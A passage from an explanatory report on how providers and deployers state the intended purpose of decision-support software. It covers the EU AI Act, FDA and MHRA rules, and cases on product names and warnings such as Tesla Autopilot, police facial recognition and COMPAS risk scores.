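| Conditions | Recent vital signs and someone free to respond | Trusting an estimate based on last night's readings |
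| Role in the decision | An alert prompts an examination | Treating the lack of an alert as an all-clear |
| Excluded uses | Diagnosis, antibiotics, discharge | Extending the tool to the next decision along |

The output needs the most care because software can only learn to predict events that someone has recorded. A tool trained on the times at which doctors ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis predicts when doctors will suspect sepsis, which is not the same as when patients fall ill. The statement should name the recorded event, even if it sounds less impressive than the one buyers care about. In Allegheny County, the statement would say "placement in foster care within two years" rather than "risk to the child".

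The conditions include the deployer's circumstances as well as the data. A hospital with one doctor covering six wards at night cannot promise an examination within 30 minutes, so the tool's purpose doesn't fit that hospital at night, however accurate its alerts are. The hospital should be able to learn this from the statement before a backlog of alerts builds up.

The statement should exclude uses that staff might plausibly try. For example, the statement for a sepsis tool might exclude using its estimate to decide when to stop antibiotics, because a doctor who has seen the estimate fall for two days may well want to stop them. The answers that testers collect from operators are a good source of exclusions. No list can be complete, so the other six parts of the statement have to be precise enough to settle cases that nobody foresaw. The provider can check this by giving the statement and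 20 borderline cases to two people who did not write it. If they disagree about which cases the statement covers, the provider should revise it.

### What counts as the purpose in European law

In the European Union, the same wording helps to decide which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. (The Act uses "operator" for any organisation in the supply chain, including providers and deployers, and not for the person who reads the output.)

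Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current text. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including where and under what conditions people will use it, as stated in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. The engineers' own intentions therefore count only if they appear in one of these sources.

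Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in the usual way, as predictable use outside the intended purpose, and adds that it may also result from predictable interaction with other systems, AI or not. This definition depends entirely on the preceding definition of intended purpose. If the stated purpose is "managing sepsis", a doctor who stops antibiotics on the software's advice has not misused it, since stopping antibiotics is part of managing sepsis. A provider that words the purpose vaguely to limit its responsibility will therefore probably increase it.

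In paragraphs 10 to 14 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains how it interprets the definition of intended purpose. Providers should describe unambiguously what a system does and where people are to use it, in all the materials the Act mentions. If those materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose will be "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The Commission says this applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

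Under the draft, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, presentation or product positioning promote that use. For example, a writing assistant's terms might forbid its use in recruitment, one of the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, while a video on the company's website shows a manager asking it to rank 40 job applicants. The video would make the exclusion ineffective. To keep the system out of the high-risk class, the company would have to take the video down and state the limit clearly and concretely everywhere it describes the product.

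These paragraphs appear to conflict with Article 3(13), because they allow foreseeable high-risk uses to fall inside the intended purpose, while the Article defines foreseeable misuse as outside it. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing in WSGR Data Advisor, take the draft to mean that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. The two positions are compatible if foreseeability matters only where the provider has not clearly limited how the system should be used. On that reading, if a company consistently limits its sepsis tool to prompting examinations, the tool's intended purpose does not change when a doctor uses it to stop antibiotics, but a company that never set that limit cannot later call the doctor's use a misuse.

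### "Decision support" is not a lighter class

The European Commission says in paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft that human involvement does not change the purpose for which a system will be used, so it does not affect whether that purpose is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. Providers often describe their products as assistive, but software that only informs a human decision is not subject to lighter rules for that reason, though deployers may assume it is. If the system is high-risk, the law requires human oversight, so the provider cannot cite that oversight as a reason for exemption.

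A system on the list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics from their data, can never use this exemption. Human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but whether the exemption applies depends on the task itself. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) gives examples from recruitment software. Tools that put CVs into a standard layout, find duplicates or schedule interviews may qualify,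 provided they do not affect the substance of a decision, but tools that score or rank candidates typically will not, even if a recruiter makes every hiring decision.

Splitting a product into several systems does not preserve an exemption either. The European Commission treats AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, including AI agents that pass work to each other. An agent that only extracts facts from job applications loses its exemption if it passes those facts to another agent that ranks the applicants.

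The Commission says that only the intended purpose determines whether a system falls within a listed use, and even for the exemption it looks at the tasks the provider intends the system to perform. DLA Piper therefore goes too far in concluding that, for recruitment tools, the draft makes a system's impact in its working environment decisive, rather than its stated purpose or positioning. But the firm is right that, in practice, a provider cannot make a ranking tool preparatory just by calling it that, because the tool's tasks are visible in the product.

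### When a deployer acquires a provider's duties

A deployer can also change a system's purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page summarises, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

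Suppose a city council buys software that summarises letters from residents. The provider's documents and advertisements all state that it is only for summarising. The council then uses it to judge which applicants qualify for housing benefit. Deciding eligibility for essential public benefits is on the high-risk list, so the council has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would need to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, register the system in an EU database and monitor it in service. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

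Few councils could do this well, since they did not train the model and may not know what data it learned from. The rule works better as a deterrent. A manager who proposes a new use for an existing tool should have to show the proposal to someone who knows Article 25 before staff start using the tool that way.

A harder case is a hospital that uses an already high-risk tool, unaltered, on patients outside the tool's stated purpose. The hospital has not put its name on the tool, and the new use did not make the tool high-risk. Article 3(23) counts some changes of purpose as substantial modifications, but its wording is "a change to an AI system", and the hospital has arguably changed only its own practice. The hospital would more clearly breach the separate duty of deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use. The European Commission is preparing further guidelines on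 Article 25, which may settle the point.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026, in part because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its author updated in October 2026:

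| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products that need third-party assessment, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Commission, the rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A deployer with an old system may therefore wait a long time for its provider to produce a statement that meets the Act's standard, and would do better to write one itself.

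The guidelines still seem to be a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Uuk's (2026) round-up of official news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, dated 24 November, does not mention a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably still use them as a starting point.

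### The American test

In the United States, the role that a provider gives the clinician can take software out of medical-device regulation altogether. Congress created this exclusion in December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets it. The software must meet four criteria in the statute:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
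- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the provider does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

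The scan-triage tools for strokes and blood clots don't qualify for the exclusion because they analyse images. Software for patients or their carers doesn't qualify either, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals. A program has a good chance of qualifying if it reads a patient's list of medicines, recommends changing one and shows the doctor the guideline behind the advice.

The criterion on independent review makes the software's role in the decision a design requirement. A provider that wants the exclusion has to give the doctor the means to disagree, and neither a bare score nor a statement that the doctor decides is enough. But the criterion concerns what the provider intends and makes possible, and a busy doctor may never open the explanation. Software can therefore meet all four criteria while its users rely on it almost completely.

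The previous version of the guidance, from September 2022, recommended that the software or its labelling state the intended use, including which professionals should use it and for which patients. It also recommended listing the required inputs and explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. The FDA's recommendations cover most of the seven parts, but they leave out the list of excluded uses, and the agency made them for software that might fall outside its oversight.

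In the 2022 version, the FDA wrote that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when there is little time to think. It therefore narrowed the exclusion, treating software as a device if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment or supports an urgent decision. One of its examples was a sepsis alert, so the imaginary sepsis tool would have been a device however carefully its provider described the nurse's role.

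The January 2026 revision relaxed the position on single recommendations when only one option is clinically appropriate. Law firms disagree about how far it also changed the agency's approach to automation bias. A provider whose product depends on that question should work from the revision's wording rather than a summary.

European and American law thus give the phrase "decision support" different weight, and a provider selling in both markets may need one statement of purpose that satisfies both. Calling the tool advisory will not lower its risk class under the AI Act, and in the United States it helps only if the clinician can check the advice.

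### Two British products near the line

Under British law, too, the maker's stated purpose determines whether software is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on 5 February 2026 to find out when products built on large language models count as medical devices. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the views of delegates from industry, medicine, regulation, universities and patient groups, and is not MHRA policy.

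One of the two products was TORTUS, a note-taking system. It transcribes a consultation, picks out the clinically relevant information and drafts notes and letters. The company has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. It is hard to say when help with documentation becomes help with a decision. A note that records chest pain on climbing stairs is documentation. If the software adds "consider angina" when nobody in the room mentioned it, the doctor has received advice. Summarising falls between these two cases, because a summary has to leave things out, and an omitted allergy can change a prescription even though the software recommended nothing.

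Delegates also raised what they called a "reliance bias paradox": clinicians are supposed to check the notes, but may stop as the system proves accurate. That would remove the last human check, even though neither the software nor the company's statement of purpose had changed.

Nu, the other product, is a health coach from the digital health company Numan, which currently presents it as a wellness tool and not a device. The company plans to have it explain customers' own blood-test results. MHRA reports that delegates saw the use of personal medical data as a key factor. They thought Nu would approach the boundary of being a device if it interpreted, or claimed to interpret, an individual's results in order to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but delegates thought it could be medical advice when given to someone taking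 drugs for obesity.

The delegates listed wording that tends to imply a medical purpose, including verbs such as "assess", "diagnose", "estimate", "evaluate" and "screen", nouns such as "disease" and "disorder", and outputs such as a change of dose or a prediction of risk linked to a condition. They added that single words cannot settle whether a purpose is medical. For example, the precise and vague sepsis statements describe the same software, but the precise one looks more medical because it contains "estimates", names a disease and predicts a risk, while the vague one only names the disease. A provider that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to prefer the vague statement, and a regulator who judged by vocabulary would reward that choice.

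The delegates also considered how the model phrases its answers. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice, but not "You may have this disease", because the second leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is weak because a frightened person may act on either sentence, and a language model can produce either from the same blood test. The delegates' more useful conclusion was that a product should be judged by its actual functions and risks, and that a stated intention or a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is insufficient.

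They also proposed that a company whose product is not a device could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product falls outside the definition of a device and how the company keeps the product's functions from expanding. MHRA could not enforce these statements, but they would give operators an account of what the product is not for, which companies outside device regulation now have little reason to write.

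### Models built for no particular purpose

All of these rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its provider cannot fill in the seven parts for every use. The large AI companies instead publish usage policies, which set out what customers may not do and the conditions for some permitted uses.

The policies in force at the end of 2025 treated high-stakes advice similarly. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. It also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy allowed uses in fields such as health care, law, finance and employment if a qualified professional reviewed the output before it became final and the customer disclosed the use of AI. These conditions applied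 to consumer products but not to tools that businesses use among themselves. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights in fields such as employment, health care and housing. The companies revise these policies often, so a deployer should record which version it relied on.

All three policies allow a model to be used in medicine and recruitment if a person reviews the result. If the Commission keeps its draft, such policies would do little to keep high-risk uses out of a model's intended purpose, because human review does not change a system's risk class. A nurse or a recruiter also cannot learn from them what the model's answers measure or which cases it handles well.

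Lawyers disagree about whose purpose counts. DLA Piper starts from the position that the user chooses the specific use of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and so defines its intended purpose under the regulations. There is a good practical case for this, because only the hospital using such a tool knows which patients it has in mind, who will read the answer and what will happen next. OpenAI cannot assess a use that a doctor invents. If companies must answer for every foreseeable use, they may withdraw useful products or restrict them until they are useless. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups fear the draft will classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk.

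However, Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider intends. DLA Piper itself notes that many companies market their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A company that earns money by suggesting a use can reasonably be expected to say whether the product is fit for it. The company also knows far more than its customers about the model's training and failures.

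Article 25 reconciles much of this. The provider still defines the purpose, but a user organisation that gives a system a new high-risk purpose becomes a provider. Under the draft guidelines, the original provider's marketing determines whether the purpose is new. If the provider has consistently limited its assistant to drafting and a bank uses it to score borrowers, the bank has changed the purpose and takes on the provider's duties. If the provider advertised the assistant for almost everything, the purpose already included credit scoring, so the bank has not changed it. Providers that market their systems more broadly should therefore keep more of the duties. This is an inference from the draft, and no court has tested it.

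Some clinicians would argue that medicine has managed off-label use for generations and needs no new principles for AI. Doctors who prescribe off-label take professional responsibility for it, tell the patient where appropriate and learn from the results. Banning the practice would deny treatment to many patients, especially children, because companies often don't seek authorisation for use in children. A doctor who understands a model's limits might deserve the same freedom to use it outside its intended purpose.

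The comparison with off-label prescribing supports knowingly departing from a system's stated purpose, but only if the system has one. A doctor who prescribes off-label starts from a drug with a fixed composition, a label and evidence for at least one use. A general-purpose model may have no authorised medical use to depart from, and its provider can replace it with a new version overnight. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a scan has no label to check, as a prescriber would, to see whether the use is off-label.

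MHRA reports that delegates at the British workshop wanted stronger measures. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice and that makers of regulated tools build in technical limits on use. They also recognised that if the regulated tools refuse more questions, patients may turn to general-purpose models that answer them.

A deployer does not have to wait for that argument to end, because it can write the missing statement itself. The provider cannot say what a general-purpose model is for in a particular hospital, but the hospital can, one approved use at a time. For example, it might approve a model for drafting discharge letters:

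> The model drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record for this admission. The doctor who treated the patient uses the draft to decide what to tell the patient's family doctor. The model covers adults leaving general medical wards and needs a complete record in English. The doctor checks every diagnosis, medicine and dose against the record before signing. The model is not for suggesting diagnoses, changing medicines or deciding whether the patient is ready to leave.

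This statement has all seven parts, and a tester can compare doctors' beliefs with it. Any use without such a statement is unapproved, which is easier to explain to staff than a list of everything a chatbot should not do. The hospital's lawyers may worry that writing down a purpose makes the hospital look like a provider. But if the use is high-risk, the use itself probably makes the hospital look like one, and it is better to learn this while still drafting the statement. The hospital should also name the model version it tested and review the statement when the provider replaces that version.

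## Names, claims and warnings that users see

A hospital may have a seven-part statement of what its sepsis tool is for, but a nurse on shift sees only the tool's name and perhaps one line of text under an alert. If those words give the wrong idea, the nurse would have to read the statement to correct it, and may never do so.

### What a short label can do

A system's name can shape what people first believe about it. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated 13 terms for vehicle automation on a scale from 1 (the human is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is). Several terms implied a division of work between driver and vehicle that didn't match their technical definitions. Such expectations can affect trust before a person has used the system.

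A label can also remind people of something they have learned. "Triage only" may be enough for a radiologist who knows that triage software cannot rule out a blockage, but a new nurse would learn almost nothing from it. Finally, a label can warn users when they are about to use the system outside its limits. Software for adult patients could display "Under 18: not covered" when a doctor opens a 17-year-old's scan.

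Whoever writes a label has to choose its name, wording, place and timing, and decide whether to name the forbidden use. For an imaginary tool that moves suspected strokes up the reading queue, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | StrokeDetect | Stroke Queue |
| Wording | "For decision support only" | "Changes reading order. Does not rule out a blockage." |
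| Place | The login page | Beside every scan in the list |
| Timing | Once, at installation | When a doctor opens or postpones an unflagged scan |
| Forbidden use | "Use clinical judgement" | "Do not skip this scan because it has no flag" |

The warning "For decision support only" is weak because a doctor who thinks an unflagged scan is healthy also believes that the software is supporting a decision. Stronger warnings, which name the forbidden use, follow from how the tool works, and a hospital would still need to test them. Naming that use could give someone the idea, but the risk is small if staff already use the tool that way.

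Where to put the warning is the easiest choice to get wrong. It has to appear when the software has found nothing, because the dangerous mistake concerns scans without a flag. A designer will naturally attach the warning to the flag, where the people making that mistake would never see it.

People also overlook faint signals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a test in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes. A small steering-wheel icon turned from green to grey when the car stopped steering itself. Most volunteers without training struggled to tell when the steering had stopped, and many who had received a short briefing still could not explain why it had.

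A more prominent warning loses its effect if it appears too often. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings and found that the visual response dropped sharply at the second viewing. Doctors will therefore respond less to a warning that appears on every scan. A warning that appears only when a doctor postpones an unflagged scan will be rarer and more relevant.

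### What drivers inferred from five names

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of a product name influencing what many people believed the product was for, although it is driving assistance rather than decision support. It keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. Researchers, regulators and courts have all examined the consequences of the name.

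Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random, without naming the carmaker or describing the system. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Every other behaviour in the survey was also most often considered safe with Autopilot.

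About 800 people answered for each name, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 15 percentage points. But Autopilot was already famous in 2018, so some respondents must have recognised the name, and their answers may reflect news reports and Tesla's reputation as well as the word itself.

The survey also found too little confidence in one product. Cadillac's Super Cruise watches the driver's eyes with a camera and gives no warning when hands leave the wheel. InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, says 27% of respondents thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist. Judging by name alone, people were less likely to think hands-off driving was safe with the one hands-free system than with two systems that require hands on the wheel.

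A later IIHS survey of 600 regular users produced a different order. According to Carrier Management, 53% of Super Cruise owners were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot owners and 12% of ProPilot owners.

| Product | Drivers who thought hands-off use safe, from the name alone | Owners comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
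| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The two surveys asked different questions, so only the order within each column is comparable. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed to the owners' answers. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners of the three products also differed, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men. A name has its clearest effect on people who know nothing else about a product, and a cautious name gives little protection once the advertising and the product itself suggest that it can do more.

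### From belief to behaviour

AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment that, unlike the two surveys, recorded how people drove. Researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and gave them brief training on a real one, Super Cruise, under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the system could do and how convenient it was, while the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and contained all the important safety information.

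The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although they had been explicitly told in training that it would not. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. Drivers in the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

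Many of the differences between the groups' beliefs persisted after they drove the car, and some grew. Because the researchers changed the name and the emphasis of the training together, the experiment cannot show how much the name contributed. It does show that a true and complete explanation can leave people with a false belief if it emphasizes the system's strengths.

### Autopilot's crashes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Tesla's Autopilot for nearly three years and closed its main inquiry on 25 April 2024. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. The agency excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time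 to avoid or to hit less hard. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how inattentive the drivers were. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of those, it had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 70 miles an hour to travel more than 150 metres. In a partly different group of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged.

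NHTSA wrote that the name "Autopilot" does not imply an assistance feature and may lead drivers to think the automation is more capable than it is. Other carmakers generally used more modest words, such as "assist" or "team". But the defect the agency identified was in the controls. Autopilot did a lot of the driving and checked only weakly that anyone was supervising it, which created what NHTSA called a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and the system's capabilities.

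The count is limited evidence about a name. Tesla does not learn of every crash, so NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate or simply compare Tesla with its rivals. Data recorders also cannot show what drivers believed. Some of these drivers may have thought that the car would stop by itself, while others may have known that it might not and looked at their phones anyway. Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, was probably like the second group. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he admitted missing motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and added that this was "not a recommended use".

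### Did better warnings work?

Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars on 12 December 2023. The company conceded that the prominence and scope of Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It sent the cars an over-the-air software update but kept the Autopilot name. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes larger alerts closer to the driver's line of sight on some models, and a week's loss of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

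The update came with a written summary that owners could choose to read, but no training. Kahn and colleagues report that users' videos show the instructions were easy to ignore.

On the day NHTSA closed its first inquiry, it opened a second to find out whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In one test with the cabin camera covered, investigators found that updated and older cars did not differ in when the warnings began.

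NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures installations, not changes in drivers' behaviour. Without a figure for miles driven, the count of twenty crashes cannot show whether the update reduced the risk either. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. A deployer's count of staff who have seen a new warning likewise does not show whether they changed their behaviour.

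### Regulators and courts on the name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided on 16 December 2025 that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (a more advanced package) were misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

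Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, as Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports. The administrative law judge rejected this argument, wrote that Tesla had used ambiguity intentionally, and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

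Tesla complied with the decision but also sued to overturn it. According to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing by 17 February, and had earlier changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla called the order "deeply flawed".

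In October 2026 Tesla dropped the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe, where it wanted approval for the system. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that the new name is "Tesla Assisted Driving" and that the American name has not changed. Tesla now sells similar technology under a bold name and a modest one, so surveying both groups of owners would make a good natural experiment.

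The private lawsuits have had mixed results. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver, George McGee, had Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake, so this case includes direct evidence of what the driver believed. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. The case is on appeal. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

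Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could hear them. One concerned a driver who died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine in California. In May 2025 the judge let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed and called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The settlement was reported in September 2026, and its terms are confidential.

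Buyers who say Tesla misled them about self-driving have had less success as a group. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out their class action status on 16 October. The judges held that the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had seen the statement at issue, which concerned the cars' hardware. They did not decide whether the advertising was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. An investigator looking into a purpose mismatch also has to ask whether each operator saw the claim, since a brochure that only the purchasing department read cannot have misled the nurses directly.

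### What carries over to decision support

Hospital staff see a product's name before they are trained to use it. Tesla's manual described the steering function as "hands-on", but the product's name still led many people to think they didn't need to keep their hands on the wheel. A sepsis tool called "SepsisDetect" could similarly mislead staff about its purpose, even if its instructions were accurate.

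The percentages do not apply to radiologists. Drivers in the IIHS survey were members of the public reacting to a word over the telephone, whereas a hospital can train its radiologists and require them to follow a procedure. The crashes also involved people's difficulty in monitoring a machine that rarely needs them, which a better name would not fix. Reading scans is active work, so a radiologist's false belief about the software is more likely to affect which scans they read, and how carefully, than to cause lapses of attention.

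A deployer that cannot change a product's name can often change the words staff see, such as the title of a column in the work list. It should leave the provider's name on a high-risk system to avoid taking on the provider's duties under the EU AI Act.

### "Investigative lead only"

Police facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Some face will always be the most similar, even if the person in the picture is not in the database. For this reason, many police forces label the results as investigative leads and tell officers that a match is not grounds for an arrest.

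The Michigan State Police put such a warning on the report that led to the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020. The warning began in bold capitals at the top, "This document is not a positive identification", and went on to explain that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Detroit police had asked for a search using a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a shop, and the software had matched it with Williams's old driving licence photograph. The police arrested Williams, who was not the thief, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

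By the standard of the table above, this was a good label. It was prominent and specific, it named the forbidden use, and it was on the document the detective was using. Between the match and the arrest, police put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video.

The line-up added almost no independent evidence, although it could pass for the further investigation that the warning called for. The software had searched a huge collection for a face resembling the one in the video, so a person comparing the photographs with the same video was likely to choose the same face. The warning made clear that a match was not enough but didn't explain what evidence would be, so detectives could follow it as they understood it and still arrest the wrong man.

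Some officers do not seem to have accepted even the basic message. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), examined 23 police departments that had kept detailed records. Fifteen of them had arrested people with no evidence connecting them to the crime other than the software's match. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The reporters knew of at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States, and there may be more because police often do not disclose that they used the software. Nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrests without the total number of searches. The records also cannot show how many arrests the warning prevented.

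When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, it replaced advice to treat a facial-recognition result as a lead with a rule that supervisors can check. The city agreed that police would not arrest anyone on the basis of a result alone, or of a line-up that followed directly from one. Police now need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. Officers can break this rule too, but a supervisor can tell from the file whether they followed it, and can't do that with the earlier advice.

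### Written cautions on COMPAS scores

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. COMPAS was designed to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole, but judges were already using its scores, which appeared in the reports they read before sentencing.

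Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret.

The court upheld the sentence but required every such report to carry a written caution. It must tell the judge that:

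- the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should;
- COMPAS was developed for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing.

The court also barred judges from relying on the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Judges may consider the score when deciding, for example, whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison.

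An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the caution given to judges about risk scores would not make them meaningfully more sceptical. The caution does not indicate how strong the criticisms are, and most judges lack the training to evaluate a risk tool, so they cannot work out how far to discount its score. They are also under pressure to use such tools, both from a justice system that promotes them and from their own wish for something more objective than intuition.

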